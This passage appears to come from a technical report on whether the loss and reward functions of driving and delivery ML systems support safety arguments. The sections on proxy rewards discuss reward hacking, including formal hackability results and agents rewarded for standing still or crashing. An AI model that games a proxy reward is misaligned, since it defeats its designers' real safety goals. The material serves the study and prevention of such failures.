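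### Putting the cost of errors in the threshold

Developers can handle unequal costs without changing the loss, provided that the loss is a proper scoring rule. This means that for images the model can't tell apart, the expected loss is lowest when the model outputs the true probability. If a share $q$ of such images contain a pedestrian, the expected value of the ordinary log loss is

$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

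and setting its derivative to zero gives $p=q$. This is why the blurred shape in the litter-bin example, a child one time in 20, got a probability of 0.05.

The absolute error $|p-y|$, with $y$ equal to 1 for a pedestrian and 0 otherwise, is not proper, although it looks just as sensible. Its expected value for the blurred shape is $0.05+0.9p$, which is lowest at $p=0$. A detector trained to minimise it would give these shapes a pedestrian probability of 0, the same as an empty road, so no threshold could separate the two.

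With accurate probabilities, costs can come in after training. Let $c_{FN}$ be the cost of a miss and $c_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm. Reporting nobody costs $p\,c_{FN}$ on average and reporting a pedestrian costs $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, so the detector should report a pedestrian when

$$p>\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

If a miss is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01, and the car brakes for the blurred shape.

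An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two models each process 10,000 frames, of which 100 contain a pedestrian:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 10 | 98 |
| Total errors | 20 | 100 |
| Cost at 99 to 1 | 1,000 | 296 |

Model A makes a fifth as many errors as model B, but B is much better when a miss is weighted 99 times as heavily as a false alarm. B makes as many errors as a program that always answers "nobody", whose weighted error total would be 9,900. The developers do not have to justify a ratio of exactly 99, since B is better at any ratio above 11. B also meets SMIRK's 7% limit on misses, while A does not.

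A and B could even be the same network with different thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 could add 96 reports, eight of them correct, about as many as accurate probabilities in that range might produce. In that case the loss served the safety metric well, and the problem with A was its threshold. An assessor should therefore check the threshold before concluding that the loss is at fault.

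AMLAS is more helpful on thresholds. One of the sample log entries records a threshold chosen to keep false positives below a limit. Another example, from Hawkins and colleagues' discussion of testing, is a system that refers patients with retinal disease, where mistaking an urgent case for one that only needs observation is an especially serious error. The developers vary the threshold, plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate, and choose an acceptable balance.

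The threshold formula relies on accurate probabilities near the threshold, and their accuracy is hard to check at 0.01. Among 1,000 frames with a predicted probability of 0.01, developers should expect ten to contain a pedestrian, but the count could easily be six or fourteen by chance.

Alternatively, developers can multiply the loss on pedestrian frames by 99 and leave the threshold at 0.5. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, this leads to the same decisions. With a real network the results may differ, because the weighting changes which mistakes training reduces first. Weighting the loss and also lowering the threshold would apply the factor of 99 twice, and the car would brake whenever the chance of a pedestrian exceeded about one in 10,000. Copying pedestrian frames to give them more weight raises the same problem.

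Many safety requirements do not give a cost ratio. SMIRK's requirement sets a limit on misses, and the developers would want as few false alarms as possible within that limit. Statisticians call this Neyman-Pearson classification. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) uses convex surrogates for this problem, but its main argument depends heavily on convexity, and the paper leaves open how to extend it to more general classifiers. *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* (2014) explains that when there are more than two possible answers, as with speed signs, calibration is relative to a whole table of costs. A proof for equal costs therefore doesn't automatically apply to a table in which reading 40 as 70 is much worse than reading it as 30.

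### Deriving a loss from a safety specification

A detector must also place its boxes correctly, and no probability threshold can correct a misplaced box. Cheng (2020), in *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems*, derived a loss from the requirements of the rest of the car. The detector finds vehicles from laser measurements, and Cheng assumes that the car's motion planner adds a fixed buffer around each reported box. Within a critical area near the car, the detector must find every vehicle, and its boxes must not deviate from the true boxes by more than a set tolerance.

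For a grid cell that contains a vehicle, the loss amounts to

$$\ell=\max(0,\ \tau-p)+\sum_{k}\max\big(0,\ |o_k-y_k|-\delta_k\big)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of a vehicle and $\tau$ is the reporting threshold. The $o_k$ are six outputs that describe the box's position, size and direction, the $y_k$ are their labelled values, and the $\delta_k$ are the tolerances. This loss is zero whenever the detector reports the vehicle and every output is within tolerance, whereas an ordinary loss reaches zero only when the prediction matches the label exactly.

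Cheng proves that if the loss is zero, enlarging the predicted box by a calculable margin makes it contain the whole labelled vehicle. For example, a tolerance of 30 centimetres both lengthwise and sideways needs a margin of just over 42 centimetres, plus allowances for errors in size and angle. An engineer can compare this margin with the planner's buffer. The proof links the loss to the requirement much more closely than calibration does, because it holds for each example and not just on average.

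The proof covers only the training examples. Cheng also describes a robust loss which, when it is zero, guarantees the same tolerances even if the network's internal features change slightly, but this guarantee also starts from training examples. In a small trial on KITTI, a public driving dataset, the critical area was 30 metres by 30 metres and the allowed change in the features was 0.001. The robust loss was already zero for some networks trained on the ordinary loss, so the trial gives little evidence that the robust loss improves anything. Cheng reports no miss rates.

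The method can also make the car too cautious. To preserve the guarantee, Cheng merges overlapping predictions into one box that contains them all, which can make a box 60% wider and 30% longer. The box for a car 1.8 metres wide could then be almost 2.9 metres wide, which fills most of a lane. Cheng treats false alarms as a performance issue in highly automated cars but a safety-critical one in driver-assistance systems, so this loss may not suit SMIRK.

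Other developers add safety penalties to an existing loss. *DriveSafer* (2026) trains a network that plans the car's path, using

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{base}}+\lambda_{\text{DAC}}L_{\text{DAC}}+\lambda_{\text{Col}}L_{\text{Col}}+\lambda_{\text{Comf}}L_{\text{Comf}}$$

The added terms penalise leaving the drivable area, coming too close to other road users, and changing motion suddenly. The collision term measures how far the path comes inside a chosen distance from each road user, averaged over scenes, time steps and road users.

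This average is not a collision rate and can rank two paths wrongly. Suppose the chosen distance is two metres, and a scene has ten road users and eight time steps. A path that runs straight into one person for one step scores $2/80$, or 0.025. A path that stays 1.5 metres from a parked car for five steps scores $2.5/80$, or 0.031, which is worse. The term may still reduce collisions overall, but the developers would have to measure that, because the term's name is not evidence of it.

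### Changing only the loss

The most direct evidence comes from an ablation, in which developers train with different losses, keep everything else the same and compare the safety metric. Liao and colleagues did this with a loss called EC-IoU. The ordinary intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the area that they cover together. EC-IoU gives more weight to the parts of the real object nearest the car. Each point in the object has the weight

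$$\omega=\left(\frac{\text{distance from the car to the object's centre}}{\text{distance from the car to the point}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

For a truck eight metres long with its centre 20 metres ahead, an exponent $\alpha$ of 2 gives the near end a weight of 1.56 and the far end 0.69. With an exponent of 4, the weights are 2.44 and 0.48.

Liao and colleagues added this loss to SparseDrive, a network that goes from sensor data to a planned path, and left the other loss terms and training settings alone. Each result is an average of ten training runs:

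| | Original loss | With EC-IoU, α = 2 | With EC-IoU, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 0.111% | 0.086% | 0.078% |
| NDS (standard detection score) | 52.43 | 51.68 | 51.46 |
| EC-IoU score | 42.46 | 43.15 | 43.25 |

The collision rate fell by 29.7% with the larger exponent, while the standard detection score (NDS) got slightly worse. A team that chose its loss by NDS would have kept the original and had more collisions. The boxes improved at the near parts of objects, which also supports the proposed explanation.

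However, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from weighting the near parts, because adding any detection term also gives detection more weight relative to SparseDrive's losses for mapping, motion, planning and depth. An exponent of zero turns EC-IoU into ordinary IoU, so another ten runs with that setting would have separated the two effects. Liao and colleagues tested only exponents of 2 and 4. They also report averages without the spread between runs, which makes a change of 0.033 percentage points difficult to judge. The scenes are recordings, so other road users could not react to the car's planned path.

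A second experiment had a better control. Liao and colleagues trained two camera-based detectors, PGD and PETR, for six more passes through the data, each with either its original loss or EC-IoU, and averaged three runs of each. NDS-USC, the score that had correlated best with simulated collisions, rose from 64.19 to 65.36 for PGD and from 64.10 to 64.79 for PETR at the larger exponent. This time standard accuracy also improved. The gains are modest, and nobody measured whether they reduced collisions for these two detectors.

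For the crossing detector, an ablation would have to use the detector's own network and images and measure misses within 50 metres. Even a clear result would show only that one loss did better than the others the developers tried.

### Comparing loss and metric across checkpoints

Developers save copies of a network, called checkpoints, during training. They can calculate each checkpoint's loss and miss rate on held-out images, then see whether the two rank the checkpoints in the same order. This takes little extra work, and EASA's LM-05 already calls for most of the data. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two rankings agree, from 1 if they match exactly to $-1$ if they are opposite.

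Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss can be a mistake even when loss and miss rate are highly correlated. Suppose five successive checkpoints have losses of 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.20, and miss rates of 30%, 18%, 9%, 6% and 8%. The rank correlation is 0.9, but the last checkpoint, which has the lowest loss, exceeds the 7% limit, while the one before it meets it. Among the last three checkpoints, the correlation is only 0.5.

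Nearly everything improves early in training, so early checkpoints are weak evidence that the loss is a good one. Late checkpoints from several independent runs are better evidence, because developers choose among models of about that quality. Even then, a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for an unusual one. Volk and colleagues found that their safety score generally followed the same trend as mAP across three detectors, but was much lower than mAP in some cases, such as Faster-RCNN on KITTI. A correlation also doesn't show that changing the loss would change the number of missed detections, since longer training could improve both.

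### Sensitivity to the weights

Most of these losses contain hand-chosen numbers, and a safety case should show what happens when they change. In the SparseDrive experiment, both exponents tested reduced collisions, by 22.5% and 29.7%, so the benefit does not seem to depend on one particular setting, but two settings are too few to show where the benefit would stop. If a small change in a weight moved the miss rate from 6% to 9%, the developers would need a strong reason for choosing that exact value, and they should expect problems whenever they retrain on new data.

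Testing every combination of loss weights soon becomes impractical. *SafeDrive* (2026) trains a driving network on a weighted sum of six losses. Multiplying all six weights by the same number leaves the best model unchanged, so there are five ratios to vary. Trying three values of each ratio gives 243 combinations, and running each combination ten times gives 2,430 runs. At about four hours a run, the time that Liao and colleagues needed for SparseDrive, one server would take 405 days. Developers would have to concentrate on the weights that express a disputed judgement, such as the penalty for a collision relative to discomfort.

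Varying the weights also can't reveal that the loss is missing a term. If a planner's loss has no penalty for unnecessary braking, every combination of weights might produce a car that stops for litter bins, and the stable results would look reassuring.

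## Reward functions in reinforcement learning

To argue that the objective of a braking controller trained by reinforcement learning is adequate, its designers have to show that driving which earns more reward also tends to be safer. This argument is usually harder to make than the corresponding one for a detector's loss.

A reward function scores single steps, but a crash usually results from a sequence of them. Suppose a car travelling at 60 km/h earns a small reward for each metre of progress and a large penalty for a collision, and a person is standing in the road. With the reaction time and braking limit that Kaul and colleagues use, the car can stop in time only if it starts to react at least 19 metres away. Every step from 30 metres down to 15 earns the same small reward, including the one that made the collision unavoidable, and the penalty arrives about a second later. The training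 algorithm has to trace the penalty back to the choice that led to it. An engineer reviewing the reward function has a similar problem, because each amount can look reasonable by itself.

The agent's choices also determine which states it visits. If $\pi$ is the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions), its expected total reward is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}F^{\pi}(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the agent does so, with later visits counting for less. A detector's average loss has the same form, with each situation weighted by its share of the images. Engineers fix those shares when they collect the data. Here the weights change whenever the policy does, so an agent can raise its total by handling difficult states better or by avoiding them. Avoidance may be what the designers want, but an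 agent that learns early to keep away from obstacles then gets little practice near them. Engineers can't correct this by copying frames, though they can start some training runs close to an obstacle.

### A price on unsafe behaviour, or a limit

Designers can put safety into the objective as a price. They define a cost $c_t$ for each step, such as 1 when a delivery robot is in a dangerous area and 0 otherwise, and subtract it from the reward:

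$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,(r_t-\lambda c_t)\Big]$$

Alternatively, they can keep the cost separate and limit it:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d$$

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent choosing actions in an environment. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) among the most popular ways to formulate safe reinforcement learning.

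Suppose the robot can take a short route, which earns 10 and spends 30 timesteps in the dangerous area, or a longer one, which earns 9 and spends 5 there. Ignoring discounting, a penalty of 0.1 per timestep gives the short route a score of 7 and the long one 8.5. With a penalty of 0.02, the scores are 9.4 and 8.9, so the robot takes the short route. The choice switches at a penalty of 0.04. Designers who use a penalty have to justify its size, although units of reward mean nothing outside the formula. With a CMDP, they could set $d$ to 20 because a hazard analysis found that longer exposure is dangerous, and an assessor could trace the figure to that analysis.

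Many algorithms solve a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) by adjusting the penalty for violating constraints during training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* compares this to a fine for minor collisions that rises until collisions are no longer worthwhile for the agent.

However, the limit applies only to an average. In the example, the best policy that meets the limit takes the short route on 60% of missions and the long route on the rest. It averages exactly 20 timesteps in the dangerous area, but spends 30 there on most missions. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses this kind of constraint, makes clear that it does not guarantee that every trajectory (one complete run through the environment) stays within $d$.

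For some hazards, an average is the wrong quantity to limit. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. A car that needs 60% of its battery on half its trips and 120% on the other half averages 90%, but it runs out of charge on half its trips. The designers need a chance constraint instead, which limits the probability that the total cost exceeds $d$. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) explains that such problems are harder to solve because whether a policy is acceptable depends on the tail of the cost distribution rather than its mean.

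*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets a similar guarantee from an ordinary CMDP through its choice of cost. Suppose a mission passes through $T+1$ states, and the acceptable probability of entering any unsafe state is $\delta$. Each unsafe state has a cost of $1-\delta/(T+1)$ and each safe state has a cost of $-\delta/(T+1)$, so a mission with $N$ unsafe states has a total cost of $N-\delta$. Constraining the average total cost to be at most zero therefore keeps the average of $N$ at or below $\delta$. Any mission that enters an unsafe state has an $N$ of at least 1, so at most a share $\delta$ of missions can enter one. Discounting weakens this guarantee slightly. The constraint can also be much stricter than necessary. If missions that enter unsafe states typically spend 50 steps in them, the constraint in effect allows only $\delta/50$ of missions to enter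 one.

### From Bragg and Habli to AMLAS-RL

An early safety argument for reinforcement learning comes from Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* It concerns systems that go on learning after they enter service:

- Goal G1: The system is acceptably safe.
  - Strategy S1: Argue over how the system reconfigures itself.
    - Goal G2: It is in a safe configuration.
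    - Goal G3: It can reconfigure safely in response to a reward or penalty.
    - Goal G4: If it cannot, it can move safely to a fail-safe state.
    - Goal G5: The fail-safe state is safe.

Bragg and Habli give no evidence for the lower goals and list the choice of reward and cost among the open problems. An overprotective choice gives up much of the system's benefit, and a lax one increases the risk. They treat this choice as support for G2 and G3, so their argument contains no separate claim about the reward that a critic could challenge. They also warn that preventing an agent from making mistakes may prevent it from learning what is safest. They suggest letting it learn in a simulator, where mistakes harm nobody, but note that the simulation may differ from reality.

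Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, offer a more practical method called AMLAS-RL. Hawkins, the first author of the original AMLAS guidance, is one of the co-authors. They keep the six stages but change much of the content:

- Scoping stays the same.
- Requirements. The agent controls behaviour directly, so the requirements on it overlap with those on the whole system. Engineers flag any violation that pursuing the goal might encourage, because it may need a separate cost.
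- Data management. Engineers apply relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance to the simulator and the states it generates. Instead of data sets, they produce a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it.
- Model learning. Developers record the reward function, and any cost function, in the development log. They may train several candidates with different rewards.
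- Verification. The independent team targets potentially unsafe scenarios, ideally including some that could expose reward hacking.
- Deployment. The log of erroneous behaviour records sequences of states, since a single output may not explain a failure.

Hiding the verification plan from developers is valuable because they could otherwise tune the reward until the agent passed the tests. Recording the reward function also fills part of the gap in the original AMLAS, where the loss appears only in sample log entries. But none of the stages specifically requires developers to show that a policy with a higher reward meets the requirements better. Imrie and colleagues advise treating the reward as minimal evidence about the agent's overall behaviour, which is sensible for testing but doesn't help developers choose a reward.

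### The delivery vehicle

The worked example is a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that carries goods to a destination. Eight unsafe zones and one obstacle lie in random positions. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per timestep. Its sensors supply 48 distance readings, and the agent sets the speed of each wheel. Imrie and colleagues give it three safety requirements:

- SR1: It reaches the destination before its energy runs out, with a probability of at least 0.6.
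- SR2: It spends no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, because longer exposure puts the goods at substantial risk.
- SR3: The probability of colliding with the obstacle is at most 0.1, because recovering a damaged vehicle puts the operators at risk.

With the signs that Imrie and colleagues evidently intended, the reward at each step is

$$R_t=\beta\,(D_{t-1}-D_t)-c_t$$

where $D_t$ is the distance to the goal and $\beta$ is what they call a discount factor. The cost $c_t$ is 0.1 in an unsafe zone, 10 for a collision and otherwise presumably 0.

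The training plan starts with 500 episodes. Each ends when the vehicle reaches the goal, hits the obstacle or has run for 500 timesteps. That time limit is twice the vehicle's energy limit, so that it explores more. After 1,000 internal test missions, the verification team runs 500 more with random positions, and 250 that start between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team also uses 5,000 missions to estimate a simplified probabilistic model, which it analyses with the model checker PRISM.

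| | Required | Internal tests | General verification | Targeted verification | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | at most 20 per mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collided with the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Successful missions in the internal tests had an average of 161 units of energy left. Imrie and colleagues accept the internal, general and model-checking results as showing compliance. They conclude that the vehicle fails SR1 and SR2 in the targeted tests, and advise returning to Stage 3 to reconsider the training and test plans. The method was therefore useful, since a team that ran only random missions would have approved the vehicle.

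### What the results support

The evidence for SR1 is weaker than it appears in the table. A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 missions has a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 63%, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. The targeted result is also inconclusive, because 57.6% of 250 missions has an interval of about 51% to 64%. SR1 doesn't specify whether the vehicle must reach 60% from every starting position or only on average. If only the average matters, a lower rate from difficult positions would not necessarily violate SR1.

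SR2 limits each mission to 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, but the test team compared that limit with an average across missions. The average of 15.94 doesn't show that every mission met the limit, because about 76% of missions could have spent 21 timesteps in unsafe zones and the rest none. The team could simply have counted the missions that went over 20. The targeted average of 23.48 does prove a violation, because an average can't exceed 20 unless at least one mission does.

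SR3 has the best support. The general tests give a collision rate between about 3% and 7%. The internal figure of 7.56% would mean 75.6 collisions in 1,000 missions, so it cannot be exact, but no plausible correction would raise it above 10%. Near the obstacle, the interval extends to about 11%, so SR3 is unproven there too.

About 32% of the internal test missions neither reached the goal nor hit the obstacle, so they must have run out of energy. Successful missions took only about 89 timesteps on average, which suggests that many of the failed vehicles got stuck rather than just moving slowly. Imrie and colleagues do not report what those vehicles were doing.

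### What the reward pays for

The reward may explain some of this. Over a mission, the progress terms sum to $\beta$ times the net reduction in distance, however long the journey takes. SR1 sets a deadline of 250 timesteps, but without discounting, an arrival after 400 earns as much progress reward as one after 100. Discounting in the learning algorithm would favour earlier arrival, but it isn't specifically tied to the 250-timestep deadline.

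If $\beta$ is 1 and distances are in metres, the penalty for 20 timesteps in an unsafe zone equals the reward for two metres of progress. A vehicle 1.5 metres from its goal that had to spend 20 timesteps in an unsafe zone to get there would therefore score better by standing still until its energy ran out. A mission like this could meet SR2 but fail SR1.

The reward also penalises one collision as heavily as 100 timesteps in an unsafe zone, and none of the requirements justifies that ratio. A 10% chance of collision, the limit under SR3, has an expected penalty of 1, while 20 timesteps in an unsafe zone, the limit under SR2, have a penalty of 2. The reward therefore penalises a mission at the SR2 limit twice as heavily as a collision risk at the SR3 limit, although SR3 protects people and SR2 protects goods. That may be defensible, for instance because both limits already reflect how bad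 the harm is, but somebody needs to make the argument.

A fixed penalty per timestep also fits SR2 badly. Two missions that spend 10 and 30 timesteps in unsafe zones receive the same total penalty as two that spend 20 each, but only the 30-timestep mission violates SR2. In the targeted tests, average time in unsafe zones rose by half. Swerving into a zone to avoid the obstacle could explain this increase, and the high collision penalty would encourage it. Developers could test that explanation by retraining with other penalties. The simulator, Safety-Gymnasium, returns reward and cost as separate signals, so they could also try a CMDP without building a new environment.

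### Errors a specification review should catch

A careful reader can find errors in the published formulas without running any code. The penalties are written as $-0.1$ and $-10$, and the formula subtracts them, so a collision would add 10 to the reward. The training code probably had the right sign, because a vehicle rewarded for hitting the obstacle would surely have hit it on more than 7.56% of missions.

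In the model-checking specification, code 2 stands for a collision and code 3 for reaching the goal. The formal version of SR1 requires the probability of code 2 to be at least 0.6, and that of SR3 requires the probability of code 3 to be at most 0.1. Taken literally, these formulas require the vehicle to collide on most missions and rarely reach the goal. They would make sense if the codes were swapped, and the reported results are consistent with that reading.

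Correcting the codes would leave other problems. The goal state requires a distance of exactly zero, which a vehicle moving in continuous space will almost never reach, so the definition needs a radius. The formal property for SR2 tracks the expected time in unsafe zones but sets no limit on it. The original wording of SR3 is ambiguous because the probability of 0.1 could apply to hitting the obstacle or to avoiding it.

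The simulation results may still be correct, but these problems show why a safety case should include the reward and the formal properties as the program implements them, along with a few hand-calculated examples. Working out the reward for a single collision would have exposed the sign error.

### Whether any proxy reward is safe to optimise

Correct signs and well-chosen prices would still leave a reward that only approximates what people want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when increasing such a proxy could make behaviour worse. They call two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

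$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward $R_1$ and a true reward $R_2$ form an unhackable pair if no switch from a policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the proxy value but lowers the true value.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom is unhackable because it never ranks a worse choice of rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Small differences in value can also matter. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable because it ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together,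 above the kitchen alone.

The robot in this example has only eight possible policies. The main result of Skalse and colleagues concerns the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities. On that set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of its visit counts. If we picture the visit counts as a point on a map, the value under each reward function rises fastest in one direction. Unless the two directions are the same, some step raises one value and lowers the other. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't change the result, because such a set still leaves room for a small step in any direction.

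The delivery vehicle's reward is therefore hackable if its penalty for unsafe zones is even slightly wrong. Suppose the penalty should be 0.2 per timestep instead of 0.1. A trip that makes two metres of progress and spends 15 timesteps in unsafe zones earns 0.5 under the actual reward and $-1$ under the correct one. Staying parked outside the zones earns 0 under both, so training on the actual reward would favour the trip.

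A safety case can't reasonably claim that such a reward is unhackable, but the result doesn't make every proxy useless. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, and call their definition arguably too strict. It also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training may never find. For any finite set of policies with at least two different patterns of visits, a non-trivial unhackable proxy exists. Developers who have saved ten trained policies can check whether the reward and the safety metrics rank them in the same order, but agreement would not cover policies that further training might produce. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing hacking in practice requires limiting the possible policies or controlling the optimisation, and they list constrained reinforcement learning as one alternative worth considering.

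A later definition is less demanding. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. For a car, the base policy could be typical human driving. This is closer to a claim that engineers could test, because it compares a policy with one existing way of driving instead of with every possible policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove, under its assumptions, that the rewards it repairs with feedback are not hackable. However, a policy can earn more true reward than the base policy and still be less safe, if its gains in speed outweigh its losses from collisions.

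### Checking a reward before relying on it

Engineers can find many flaws in a reward by calculating what it pays for particular trajectories. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight sanity checks and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. The results describe research practice at the time rather than current products, but they were poor:

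- At least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, instead of measuring outcomes only.
- Knox and colleagues could compare two drives in nine cases. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher total to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked.
- None of the nine demanded safer driving than their estimate for a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.)
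- All eight research teams that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error.

The comparison with drunk drivers uses an indifference point. Let $G$ be the total reward for a drive. The reward ranks staying parked equal to setting off with a probability $p$ of success when

$$G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{success})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Solving for $p$ gives the maximum crash risk, $1-p$, at which the expected reward for a trip is no lower than the reward for parking. For the delivery vehicle, assume again that $\beta$ is 1, with no unsafe zones on the route and no discounting. A two-metre trip then earns 2 if it succeeds and $1-10=-9$ if it ends in a collision halfway. Parking earns 0, so $p$ is 9/11 and the maximum crash risk is about 18%. The maximum is about 10% for a one-metre trip and 33% for a four-metre trip, whereas SR3 allows 10% at any distance.

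That reward has mixed results on the full set of checks. Knox and colleagues say that failing any of the first four checks reveals a problem, while failing any of the others is a warning.

| Check | Question for the designers | Delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Does the reward encourage a way of behaving instead of measuring the outcome? | It pays for progress, with no separate reward for arriving |
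| Preference orderings | Does it rank pairs of trajectories as people would? | Yes for parking against crashing halfway on a short trip |
| Indifference points | How much risk does it tolerate? | Up to 18% on a two-metre trip, against a limit of 10% |
| Learnable loopholes | Does any bad behaviour of the trained agent pay? | Standing still may pay when an unsafe zone blocks the way |
| Missing attributes | Does it ignore an outcome that matters? | It has no term for the energy deadline |
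| Redundant attributes | Does it count one outcome twice? | No obvious case |
| Trial-and-error design | Did the designers tune it to improve the agent's results? | The paper gives no reason for choosing 0.1 and 10 |
| Incomplete description | Are the reward, discounting, time step and ending conditions all on record? | The paper gives no value for $\beta$ |

The reward does avoid one well-known loophole, in which an agent drives in circles to collect a reward for progress again and again. This vehicle loses as much by moving away from the goal as it gains by approaching it. Imrie and colleagues themselves suggest another possible omission, which is that the vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse. The reward would not discourage this, although reversing could be dangerous for some goods.

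One objection to the indifference check is that a large collision penalty may teach an unskilled agent not to move at all. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start with a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. If designers raise the penalty over time, the safety case has to describe the whole schedule, because the earlier penalties also shaped the policy.

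A reviewer who compares only a few trajectories by hand can miss others that the reward function ranks wrongly. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a score for how well a reward function's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's. It doesn't require anyone to write down the true reward, which suits safety engineers who can recognise a dangerous mission more easily than they can assign it a number. But a single score doesn't show which comparisons went wrong. If ten missions give 45 pairs and the reward function ranks only three pairs differently from the experts, those three may be the ones that involve collisions.

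In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), practitioners used the coefficient while tuning reward functions. Compared with unguided design, their final rewards produced policies that succeeded at the task more often, and they reported a 30% lower mental workload. They still went through 40 iterations, and revising a reward that often may fit it to the particular trajectories used for scoring. A developer could guard against this by asking experts to rank a second set of missions, including near-collisions, and comparing the reward with that ranking only after tuning.

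## What testing the trained model can show about its objective

After training, developers can test the model directly, which is usually easier than reasoning about its loss or reward. Good results are some evidence for the adequacy claim, because an objective that conflicted badly with safe behaviour would often produce a model that fails visibly. But a test supports the claim only if a model trained on a bad objective would probably have failed it. For example, the skin-lesion classifier that relied on doctors' ink marks did well on held-out images because they contained the same marks.

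### Independent verification in AMLAS

In Stage 5 of AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues require at least one verification activity for every ML safety requirement. This can be a test on new data, a formal proof, or both. The more critical the model, the more independent verification must be from development. For a medical model, this might mean using test data from a different hospital, and perhaps also a separate team or organisation. The developers don't see the verification data, because they might otherwise fix the model's answers on that data without improving it in general.

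The pattern for the stage looks roughly like this:

- Goal G5.1: The model satisfies {ML safety requirement}.
  - Strategy S5.1: Argue over testing, formal verification or both.
  - Justification J5.1: {why this combination is good enough}.
    - Goal G5.3: The model satisfies the requirement on the verification data.
      - Solution: {test results}.
      - Goal G5.6: The test platform and environment are close enough to the real ones.
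    - Goal G5.4: The model satisfies {formally specified properties}.
      - Justification J5.2: {why these properties capture the requirement}.
      - Solution: {formal verification results}.
      - Goal G5.8: The formal model represents the learnt model, and its assumptions hold.
  - Goal G5.2: The verification is independent of the development.
    - Solution: {verification log}.

The independence covers the data and the people but not the metric. G5.1 repeats a requirement from Stage 2, so if that requirement specifies a bad way to count errors, an independent team will count them the same way.

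Hawkins and colleagues want testers to examine boundary cases and conditions known to cause trouble. In one of their examples, a network predicts a car's stopping distance, and testers try evenly spaced values of temperature, humidity and precipitation. The network is safe at all but three of these points, so the testers may need more data around those three to find where the network becomes unsafe. If the grid had 8,000 points, the failure rate would be about 0.04%, and an average would hide the three failures.

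A formal proof can cover every input in a region, including inputs that no tester would think to try, and it holds regardless of how often each input occurs. For an aircraft control system, the DeepSafe method identified regions of the inputs in which a network always advises a "weak left" turn. Proofs about camera images are much less informative, because nobody can write down which pixels make a pedestrian. They typically start from one labelled image and show that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Hawkins and colleagues point out that such a result reveals little about how the network performs in rain. It also doesn't show that the network's answer on the starting image is right. If annotators never marked people in wheelchairs and the detector misses one, engineers could prove that it still misses that person after any such small change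 to the image.

### How tight a bound the data can give

EASA wants a number for how much worse a model might do in operation than in development. Under Objective LM-04, applicants provide bounds on the generalisation gap:

$$G(f,D_{\text{train}})=\big|E_{\text{out}}(f,m)-E_{\text{in}}(f,D_{\text{train}},m)\big|$$

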